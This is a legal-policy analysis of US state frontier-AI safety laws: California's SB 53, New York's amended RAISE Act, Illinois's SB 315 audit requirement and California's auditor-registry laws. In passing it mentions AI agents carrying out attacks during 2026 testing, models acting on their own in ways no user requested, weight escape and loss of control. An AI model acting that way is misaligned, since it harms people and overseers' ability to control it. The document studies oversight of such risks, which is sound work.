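Before SB 53, generally no statute punished a company simply for breaking its own safety policy, though the company might have lost some public trust. A large frontier developer now commits a violation when it fails to comply with its framework, even if nobody is harmed. This requirement is the closest SB 53 comes to regulating how companies train and test models, because it makes a company's promises about testing binding.

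It also gives the company a reason to promise little, because a company that commits to more precautions takes on more legal risk. One framework might bar release until two outside laboratories have tested whether a model can help with biological weapons, while another might commit the company to "consider external testing where appropriate". A company that skipped the outside tests would clearly violate the first framework but probably not the second.

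SB 1047 would have partly offset this incentive by having courts weigh the quality of a company's protocol after a disaster. Under SB 53, a weak framework that covers all ten topics carries no penalty, though an injured person might still cite that weakness in an ordinary negligence suit.

Publication puts some pressure on companies to keep their commitments firm. Customers, journalists and competitors can compare frameworks, and a company that replaces a firm promise with a loose one must publish its reasons. Anthropic made a related argument in its letter supporting SB 53. It expected that without a law, competition would push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programs, and it valued having the same transparency rules for all of them. That argument is persuasive about disclosure, which the law requires, but less so about the strength of the safeguards, which each company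 still chooses.

### What whistleblowers can do in court

SB 53 gives some employees stronger remedies than it gives the state. Its whistleblower provisions apply to every frontier developer, including those with revenue below $500 million. They protect *covered employees*, meaning those whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

A covered employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act's disclosure rules, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The company may not retaliate or use a contract to prevent such a report. These protections do not cover disclosures to journalists.

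An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and, if successful, recover attorney's fees. If the employee shows that retaliation more likely than not contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons.

Before trial, a judge who finds reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred must grant the employee appropriate temporary relief, which might include a return to work. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees into silence. The order stays in effect during an appeal.

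Large frontier developers must also let a covered employee report concerns anonymously within the company. They must update the employee on the investigation every month and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, excluding any whom the employee has accused.

The trade groups argued that existing California law already protects employees who report illegal conduct, and that "substantial danger" is too subjective. But the older law helps little when a company does something dangerous but legal, which is quite possible in a field with few rules. The working group had pointed to this gap, and SB 53 closes it only for covered employees. A programmer with no safety role can use the older law to report a violation of SB 53, but does not get the new protection for reporting danger alone.

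### What the legislature cut

The legislature made most of its cuts to the bill in the last weeks before passage. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis dated 16 July, describes a much stronger version.

| | Committee version, July 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, unknowing violation | Up to $10,000, with 30 days to correct a first one | Up to $1 million, depending on severity |
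| Knowing violation that creates a serious danger | Up to $1 million; up to $10 million if repeated | Up to $1 million, depending on severity |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors, freelancers, unpaid advisers and board members | Employees responsible for safety risks |
| Revenue test for the main duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published | Confidential summaries to the state |
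| Theft of model weights | Reportable in itself | Reportable if it leads to death or injury |
| First model to reach a company's own danger threshold | Reportable | Not reportable in itself |

When the bill came back on 11 September, a second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), listed among the changes a reduction in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The $10 million limit had applied only to companies that knowingly and repeatedly created a serious danger. For lesser violations, the final law raised the maximum and removed the right to correct a first mistake. The trade groups complained that a paperwork error could now cost $1 million and asked for at least 60 days to fix problems. A court would have to consider the low severity of such an error, so a penalty near the maximum seems unlikely.

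Losing the audit requirement probably mattered more. The July version would have required an independent auditor to check whether a company had followed its safety protocol and to identify any part too vague to check, which would have discouraged vague promises. The auditor would also have sent a summary to the attorney general, who must now rely on public documents, confidential reports and whistleblowers to find violations. The committee had argued that companies should not assess their own compliance, but it delayed the requirement to 2030 because there were few qualified auditors.

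The September analysis notes that the bill's whistleblower protection no longer covers contractors such as outside auditors and red-teamers. The change narrowed another source of information, because these people may know a great deal about a model's dangers but depend on the developer for future work.

Newsom has since moved toward restoring much of this. In September 2026, after the attacks by AI agents, he ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law, including independent checks on companies' frameworks. By then, California had passed laws that regulate AI auditors but don't require developers to hire them. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the agencies' recommendations include mandatory testing by independent auditors, protection for contractors and former employees, wider incident reporting, and a reporting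 deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days.

The report also proposes a power that no version of SB 53 contained. State officials could order a developer to halt a model immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The developer could challenge the order in court. None of this is law, and UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that the legislature would have to approve it. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly once he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

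### Federal and local rules

SB 53 lets developers meet its incident-reporting duties by following a designated federal standard. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if it is intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk and its reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. The federal standard does not have to require reports to California. A developer that notifies the office that it will use the federal standard counts as complying with the state's reporting rules to the extent that it meets the federal ones.

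This mechanism can give federal guidance more legal force than it has on its own. Suppose a federal agency published voluntary guidance with a ten-day deadline for reporting incidents, and California designated it. A developer that chose to follow the guidance but reported on day 14 would violate California law, even though it had broken no federal law and had met the state's ordinary deadline. The developer can withdraw its choice by telling the office, and the office must revoke the designation if the federal standard becomes too weak. The mechanism covers only incident reporting, so a developer that uses it must still publish its framework and transparency reports.

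SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, but this clause changes little because the Constitution already makes federal law supreme. Its severability clause is more useful to California. If a court struck down the duty to report incidents, for example, the duty to publish a framework could survive.

The act also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If a defense contract prohibited a company from disclosing anything about a classified system, the company would not have to report an incident in that system to California. Federal agencies can thus displace parts of SB 53 by contract, without action by Congress. The exception seems narrow, since a contract that merely made compliance inconvenient would not strictly conflict with the act.

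SB 53 restricts California's cities and counties in much the way that the state resists being restricted by Washington. It overrides any local rule adopted on or after 1 January 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, where several of the leading developers are based, therefore cannot require the audits that the legislature removed. SB 53 does not stop the city from regulating other aspects of AI, such as how its own police use facial recognition.

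## New York's RAISE Act and its rewriting

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, more than three months before Governor Newsom signed SB 53. Like the vetoed SB 1047, the bill would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to replace most of its text with SB 53's. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

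### The version the legislature passed

Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, both Democrats, sponsored the bill. The Senate approved it almost unanimously on 12 June, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million. Its duties applied to any *large developer*, a company that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models. The bill set no revenue threshold, so it could have covered a start-up with wealthy investors and few customers.

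The bill also counted a model made from a frontier model by *knowledge distillation* as a frontier model if its training compute cost more than $5 million. In distillation, a developer uses a large model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities. This can take far less compute than training the original, so a compute threshold alone may miss the smaller model.

This clause applied only to developers that also met the $100 million spending test. A company that trained a model for $150 million and then distilled it into a smaller one for $6 million would have had the same duties for both, but a start-up whose only spending on frontier models was $6 million to distill another company's model would have had none of these duties.

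The bill barred large developers from deploying any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of *critical harm*. This meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, from either of two causes:

- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a model acting without meaningful human intervention, in a way that would be a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it.

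Harm inflicted by another person counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. These conditions partly met the objection, raised earlier against SB 1047, that developers would be held responsible for whatever other people did with their models.

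As in SB 1047, deployment included most use of a model inside the company. Before deploying a model, the developer had to adopt safeguards, publish a safety and security protocol, and keep detailed test records. The attorney general could request the full protocol, with only the redactions that federal law required.

The attorney general could have sought up to $10 million for a first breach of these duties and up to $30 million for a later one. The attorney general could also have asked for an injunction, for instance to stop a release, so the bill, like SB 1047, would have let the state act before anyone was hurt.

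### Why the governor wanted changes

Technology companies lobbied against the bill, and Hochul took nearly all the time she had to decide on it. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity".

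That was a fair criticism of the release ban, which, like SB 1047's, depended on a risk that nobody had an agreed way to test. It applies less well to the bill's reporting and publication duties, which specified in some detail what a developer had to publish and when. The amendments removed the release ban rather than making it more specific.

Hochul also said she wanted consistency with California. In her announcement, reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, she described the law as a "unified benchmark" for the leading technology states while the federal government failed to act. A company operating in both states would find one set of definitions easier to follow than two. But the legislature could have matched California without weakening its own bill only if California had adopted New York's stricter rules, and Newsom had already vetoed a similar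 bill.

According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, Hochul reportedly threatened to replace the bill with all of California's law or veto it. Bores then negotiated a compromise that used much of the Californian text but kept several of New York's provisions. They enacted it through a procedure New York calls a *chapter amendment*, in which the governor signs the original bill and the legislature passes a separate one with the agreed changes.

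Hochul signed the original act on 19 December 2025. The legislature finished passing the amendments on 11 March 2026 and Hochul signed them on 27 March, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after it became law. The stricter version therefore seems to have been in force, on paper, for about a week before the amendments moved the effective date to January 2027.

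In November 2025, while Hochul was still considering the bill, a network of super PACs called Leading the Future announced plans to oppose Bores in his 2026 race for Congress. A *super PAC* is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with a candidate. The network's backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI itself expressed support for the amended law, as did Anthropic.

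The network named Bores as a target after the legislature had passed the bill, too late to change the vote. The campaign may have been more useful as a warning to legislators considering similar bills elsewhere. At the signing, Bores said that the law's supporters had defeated last-minute attempts by "AI oligarchs" to wipe it out, and called it the country's strongest AI transparency law.

### What the amendments changed

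The amending bill repeals the original provisions and replaces them with new ones (New York State Senate, 2026).

| | Version passed in June 2025 | Version signed in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model test | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute; some distilled models | More than 10^26 operations |
| Company test | More than $100 million spent on training compute | More than $500 million in annual revenue for most duties |
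| Harm to people | At least 100 killed or seriously injured | More than 50 killed or seriously injured |
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Prohibited | No express prohibition |
| Full safety document | Available to the attorney general on request | No express right of access |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
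| Injunction under the act | Yes | No |
| Registration with the state | No | Yes, for large frontier developers |

The law takes its definitions of catastrophic risk, critical safety incident and large frontier developer from California's SB 53. Its duties to publish a frontier AI framework and a transparency report also follow California's. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes the removal of the release ban as perhaps the most significant change. New York, like California, now relies on companies to write their own safety rules and penalizes large companies that break theirs.

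New York's law requires slightly more of the framework than California's. A large frontier developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" each one. Gluck writes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that the change of verb may make no practical difference. The words "in detail" could matter more, because the attorney general could cite them to argue that a framework full of vague promises does not comply.

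### A shorter deadline for a shorter list

New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours begin when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If engineers have that evidence on Monday morning, the report is due on Thursday morning, even if the company takes two more weeks to reach a formal conclusion. Companies have less room to delay in New York than in California, where the law does not specify when a developer has discovered an incident.

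But the amendments also reduced what companies have to report. The 2025 version required them to report the theft or escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of safety controls, and a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. Companies had to report these events even if nobody was hurt, provided the event was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended law uses California's narrower list, which generally leaves out thefts and attacks that hurt nobody.

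The 2025 wording might well have covered the attacks that AI agents carried out during testing in 2026. The state might have learned more from a longer list of reportable incidents with a 15-day deadline than it does from the present list with a three-day deadline.

New York and California can both let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting standard, but New York requires those developers to send it a copy of each report at the same time they send it to federal authorities. Large frontier developers in New York also need the state's agreement if they want to summarize risks from internal use less often than every three months, while California only requires them to give notice of another reasonable schedule.

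### The link to New York

The act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". SB 53 has no equivalent limit. The legislature included this wording in its original bill, rather than adding it later at Hochul's request.

A chatbot that New Yorkers can use would meet the test wherever its developer trained it, so the limit excludes few commercial models. It matters more for unreleased models. If a company trained a model in Texas and only its staff in San Francisco used it, New York's law would apparently not apply, but it probably would if staff in a New York office also used the model.

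The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the limit may give New York's law a better chance than SB 53 against a dormant Commerce Clause challenge. It helps New York argue that it is regulating activity within its borders. But California's pork law also applied only to sales within the state, and producers still argued that it controlled farming elsewhere. A court would still have to consider how much New York's duties burden developers in other states, though publishing documents is a fairly light burden.

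The law exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a state-backed research consortium. A large university can have more than $500 million in revenue, so without the exemption it could count as a large frontier developer if it trained a model of this size.

The 2025 bill exempted academic research at accredited universities anywhere, but the amended law exempts only universities in New York. A Massachusetts university would not be exempt if its model operated in New York. The change has little practical effect while universities cannot afford frontier models, but favoring local institutions is an odd choice in a law that may be challenged for discriminating against interstate commerce.

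### Penalties and the argument that someone else was responsible

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. As in California, these penalties apply only to large frontier developers and cover the same kinds of violation. The act, like its 2025 version, does not allow individuals to sue.

The higher limit for later violations could make a large difference if courts count each day of a breach as a separate violation. A developer that ignored a safeguard in its framework for 100 days would then face a maximum penalty of $298 million, compared with $100 million in California.

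The amended act gives the attorney general only the civil penalty, although Gluck's comparison also lists injunctions among New York's remedies. The act leaves remedies under other laws in place. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push* notes that the attorney general keeps broad civil authority over violations of law, so the office might be able to use that authority to seek an injunction against a company.

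A large frontier developer may argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or critical safety incident. The 2025 version had a similar clause. The clause preserves the developer's right to make this argument but does not make it a complete defence. If a criminal used a model to help build a weapon, the developer could blame the criminal for the deaths but would still have to report them within 72 hours. The clause might help the developer persuade a court to set a lower penalty.

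To address a related concern, Hochul's memorandum said that developers reporting an incident with a model someone else had modified could describe the limits of their own knowledge, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended text contains no such clause, but an open-weight developer could presumably still explain those limits in its report.

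### The new office and who pays for it

California's law sends incident reports to an existing disaster-response agency, while New York's creates an office within the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates the state's banks and insurers. The state calls it the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). The office will receive incident reports and risk summaries, and must consider passing them to the attorney general where appropriate. From 2028, it will also publish an annual report with anonymized information on incidents and any changes to the law that it recommends.

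DIGIT can make rules to implement the act, and may consider new reporting or publication requirements where they would help safety and transparency. The act's examples include requiring further information after an incident and having frameworks sent directly to DIGIT. This rulemaking power is probably New York's most important addition. DIGIT could require a detailed follow-up report after an incident without waiting for a new statute. California's Department of Technology can recommend changes to the definitions in SB 53, but the legislature has to adopt them.

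This power has limits. A rule specifying what companies must disclose would fit the act's purpose much better than one forbidding them to release a model, particularly since the legislature removed that prohibition. Hochul has said that the state could require an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), but the state would probably need new legislation to do that.

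New York also requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the official text, bars them from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current statement. The statement must give the company's names and addresses, three contacts and its major owners. A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5 percent or did so in the previous five years. A publicly traded company has to list only owners of at least 50 percent.

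Companies must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes owners. The requirement resembles a license, but the act does not let the office reject a company because its models are dangerous. The office will publish a list of companies that have filed.

After notice and a hearing, the office can penalize a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file or leaves false information uncorrected. A company that did not file for a year would owe $365,000. That is little money for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, but the attorney general might also seek the act's larger penalties for failing to send a required document.

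Large frontier developers also pay for the office. DFS will divide the costs of administering the act among them *pro rata*, though the act does not specify whether their shares depend on revenue, compute or something else. New York budgeted $10.4 million for implementation, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. If the office cost that much each year and ten companies split the bill equally, each would pay about $1 million a year, roughly the maximum penalty for a first violation. The fee gives the office funding that does not come entirely from taxpayers, which should help it hire technical staff.

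The act lacks SB 53's whistleblower protections, so staff who fear retaliation have to rely on other laws. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has nevertheless invited AI workers to send confidential complaints through her office's website. Her office may need these complaints because neither the act nor its amendments require outside audits.

### What has begun and what starts in January

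The state began preparing well before the law's start date. On 21 September 2026, Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, as deputy director for the RAISE Act, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. DFS staff with technology and cybersecurity experience were already working on the law.

The state has since opened an online portal where companies can register. The disclosure section takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to its official text, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that DFS has told companies to register by then. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) instead described registration as compulsory from November. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a state spokesperson would not explain how the state would enforce registration.

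On 10 November, Hochul launched a research center at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. More than 80 scientists will contribute, using Empire AI's computers. The RAISE Act does not require companies to give the center access. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the center can study only what companies make public, so it may not be able to test a dangerous model before release.

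A week later, James created a unit to lead her office's enforcement of the act and other AI laws, as Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) reports. The unit will also provide technical expertise to other investigations. This expertise should help with frameworks, because lawyers may need it to tell whether a company ran the tests it promised.

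Starting on 1 January 2027, large frontier developers must have a published framework and a current disclosure statement, and the state can penalize those that do not. From the same date, all frontier developers, including smaller ones, must report critical safety incidents and publish a transparency report with each new frontier model.

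## Illinois's SB 315 and mandatory audits

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, copies most of California's and New York's laws on frontier AI developers and adds a yearly audit by an independent third party. Illinois is the first state to require such audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York require the largest developers to follow their own published safety rules, but not to hire an outside auditor to check that they do.

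Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech sponsored the bill, which the legislature passed in May 2026. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July (Digital Policy Alert, *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). The Daily Herald quoted him as saying that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but that many of them were "captive to special interests".

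OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a related California bill. Two years earlier, OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, which also required yearly audits, and Anthropic had worried about how the state would regulate the auditors. Their support for SB 315 may mean they did not expect its audit to be very burdensome, or that they wanted their competitors to face the same check.

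### What Illinois copied and what it changed

The enrolled text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes its main definitions from California's SB 53, including the threshold of 10^26 operations and the $500 million revenue test. The framework must cover the same ten topics, and the rules on transparency reports and false statements are nearly the same. The 72-hour deadline for incident reports, the registration of large developers and the scale of penalties come from New York.

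Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours to both the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. As in New York, the 72 hours start once the developer has reason to believe that an incident has occurred. If life is in imminent danger, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

Large frontier developers must renew their registration every year, compared with every two years in New York, and pay a share of the state's cost of administering the act. Registration applies to companies that develop, deploy or operate a frontier model at least partly in Illinois, but the audit requirement has no such geographic limit.

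Illinois protects more whistleblowers than California does. SB 315's main protections cover only staff who deal with the risk of safety incidents, but it also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to bar retaliation against any employee who reports a violation of SB 315 in good faith. That act already protected employees who told a government agency about a substantial and specific danger to public safety. A programmer with no safety role could be protected for reporting a dangerous model to an Illinois agency even if the company had broken no law. This may help few programmers, since most of the largest developers are headquartered in California.

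California can accept a federal standard in place of its own incident-reporting rules, while Illinois can accept one in place of any part of its act, to the extent that the developer meets that standard. However, Illinois can do this only if the federal standard requires independent audits substantially equivalent to its own. A federal rule covering only incident reports might therefore qualify in California but not in Illinois. A draft bill in Congress does include an audit requirement.

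The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but two of its most important duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The text gives no later date for the other duties, so they presumably begin in 2027.

| Duty | Who has it | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | 1 January 2027 |
| Publish a transparency report with each new frontier model | All frontier developers | 1 January 2027 |
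| Respect the whistleblower protections | All frontier developers | 1 January 2027 |
| Register and pay a share of the state's costs | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2027 |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2027 |
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2028 |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if that is later |

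The delay makes little difference to the framework, because California already requires large developers to publish and follow one. The delay gives companies and auditors about 18 months from the signing to prepare for the audit.

### How the audit works

The company chooses its own auditor. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. The act does not create a license for auditors or require the state to approve the company's choice. An accounting firm that had already hired a few AI safety specialists might therefore qualify.

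Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The company may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. The act does not expressly stop an auditor from selling the company other services, and a court would have to decide whether a large consulting contract counts as a financial interest. The act also allows the company to use the same auditor indefinitely and to hire the auditor's staff afterwards. The auditor must disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on the audit.

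The company must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes. To protect secrets, it can require the auditor to read the materials on its premises, limit note-taking and forbid copying. These limits are reasonable for files that a foreign government might want to steal, but they could slow the review of a large body of test records. The act does not mention staff interviews or direct access to the models, so an auditor who wanted either would have to argue that it fell within "materials".

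The audit checks whether the company complies with Section 10 of the act, which requires it to publish and follow a framework. It does not have to assess whether a model is safe. If a framework promises that specialists will test each new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, and that a senior executive will review the results before release, the auditor would look for the test records and the executive's review. It would not have to repeat the tests or judge whether the company had set its danger threshold too high. Digital Policy Alert describes the act as including a "testing requirement", which is misleading if it suggests that auditors must test models.

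The act requires a narrower audit than the one Skadden describes, which would cover the company's compliance with the act's obligations in general. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor need not check compliance with them, but must check any commitments the company makes in its framework about handling incidents.

One duty in Section 10 could lead an auditor to examine the danger itself. A company may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models. If a company announced that a model gave no meaningful help to weapon-makers, an auditor checking that statement would have to compare it with the company's evidence. If internal test records contradicted it, the auditor would have good reason to report a violation.

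The auditor then writes a signed report, which must cover:

- whether the company has substantially complied with Section 10;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommended improvements;
- the company's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff responsibility and enough authority;
- the audit's methods and the kinds of information reviewed;
- the people involved and any conflicts of interest.

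Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the emergency agency. The company makes the redactions, on the same grounds as for its other published documents, and must generally explain them. It must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. The two offices can request access to the report, but the act entitles them only to a redacted version. The attorney general would have to use other legal powers to obtain the rest.

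The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit. A company could hire its first auditor in December 2028, receive the report the following spring, and publish it a month later. The first public reports could therefore appear nearly three years after the signing.

### What happens after a bad audit

A company that receives a bad audit report must publish the finding, and the attorney general can use it as evidence in a lawsuit over the underlying violation. The report does not automatically lead to a penalty, and the company does not have to follow the auditor's recommendations, withdraw a model or delay the next one.

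Only the attorney general can sue for the act's main penalties, which apply only to large frontier developers. The maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, the same as in New York. The grounds for these penalties are the same as in California and New York, except that Illinois adds failing to have an audit. The emergency agency can charge $1,000 a day for registration failures, the same amount as in New York. As in New York, individuals cannot sue under the act, and it does not expressly provide for injunctions.

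A $1 million penalty might cost less than a thorough audit, so a company that cared only about money could be tempted to skip its first audit. It would face a penalty of up to $3 million for skipping the next, and customers and investors would probably want an explanation.

An unfavorable audit could matter mostly because it limits what a company can later say about its compliance. Once an auditor has told a company that it is breaking its framework, the company can no longer easily claim in good faith to be following it, and repeating that claim in public risks a second violation. A favorable audit does not rule out a lawsuit, because the attorney general can still sue over a breach that the auditor missed or thought minor.

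The report would also be useful outside Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three state laws together set a national standard in practice, since developers release the same models everywhere. A company will probably publish one framework for all three states, so an audit done for Illinois could show the attorneys general of California and New York that the company had broken their laws too.

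### California's laws for AI auditors

California Governor Newsom signed two auditing bills on 9 September 2026, neither of which requires developers to hire an auditor. SB 813 sets up a way to recognize expert auditors, and AB 1405 regulates anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law.

The final text of California's SB 813, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to create a designation for *independent verification organizations*, auditors with proven expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and choosing how to measure them. By 1 January 2028, the agency must set the application requirements, approval criteria and procedures for suspending an organization. It must consider technical skill, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies under assessment. Designated organizations must report on their methods and funding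 every year.

SB 813 expressly does not require developers to use one of these organizations or to have an audit. The office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary. An earlier draft would have created a state commission to write a set of safety standards for AI systems and a more advanced set that went beyond legal compliance. The legislature removed the commission and both sets.

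A developer that chooses an audit gets a small legal benefit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant to the case but does not decide it, and the law gives the developer no immunity or presumption in its favor. The developer could cite the audit as evidence of care, and the injured person could still argue that the audit was poor or that the developer ignored its findings. The benefit will be uncertain until the state identifies suitable standards, a task the final text leaves largely to working groups.

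AB 1405 sets mandatory rules for auditors. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires the agency to open a public registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a *covered AI audit*, meaning an audit of the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law, without registering.

California's independence rules are more detailed than Illinois's. A registered auditor cannot evaluate systems that it designed or operated for the company. People working on an audit cannot seek a job with the company during the audit. Former employees of the company who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit must generally wait 12 months before auditing it. The auditor's report must disclose the audit's limits, including any important evidence the auditor could not see. Licensed accountants can meet several of these requirements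 by following their profession's standards.

The public can report an auditor's misconduct through the registry. The agency can remove an auditor after giving notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem, and it can refer the case to the attorney general.

California's AB 1405 may not apply to the Illinois audits. It does not affect audits that another statute already required before it took effect, and Illinois's requirement starts a year before California's registry. An auditor could still register in California to reassure clients. Illinois could amend its own act to adopt California's independence rules.

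### Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts

Legislators in two other states have proposed outside reviews of frontier developers. Michigan's HB 4668, which Representative Sarah Lightner introduced in 2025, would require a yearly third-party audit of a developer's safety protocol. It would cover developers based on spending rather than revenue, with a threshold of $100 million a year on computing power for their models. In Massachusetts, Senator Barry Finegold's bill S.37 closely follows SB 1047, with a threshold of 10^26 operations and a cost test of $100 million, and would require a yearly outside review of compliance. Neither bill had become law by July 2026, when DLA Piper (2026) described Illinois's act as the only American AI law to require third-party audits. Both legislatures end their two-year sessions around the new year, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that had not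 passed by then.

### Whether audits would make frontier AI safer

The main argument for audits is that what a company publishes cannot show whether it keeps its promises. Developers have good reasons to keep some test results and security measures secret, and outsiders may lack the expertise to interpret the rest. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that financial accounts and consumer products receive stricter outside scrutiny than AI systems do. They want auditors to see confidential information and publish conclusions that others can rely on. Some co-authors work for AI model evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the demand for audits.

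Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, an auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, while at the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by it. They recommend the first level, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The top two are not yet feasible. Illinois does not specify a level, so two audits could both satisfy the law but deserve very different amounts of trust.

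#### Too few auditors

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" in a letter opposing an earlier version of AB 1405. They wrote that the field lacked standards for audits and auditors' conduct, and that it didn't have enough resources for complex work. They wanted auditors to be professionally certified and to face legal consequences for misconduct.

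A legal requirement is one of the better ways to end the shortage of specialist auditors, because few firms will hire specialists for audits that nobody has to buy. Demand will also be small in the first year, since few companies both train models above the compute threshold and have enough revenue to be covered. Standards are harder to produce on time. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which are much better established in accounting than in AI safety. California's criteria for expert auditors are not due until the Illinois audits begin, and its registry is due a year later. The first reports will probably vary considerably in quality.

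#### The company pays

An auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient with its client. Illinois bans tying an auditor's payment to the result, which prevents the crudest form of influence. But a company can still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year, and SB 315 does not require it to explain the change.

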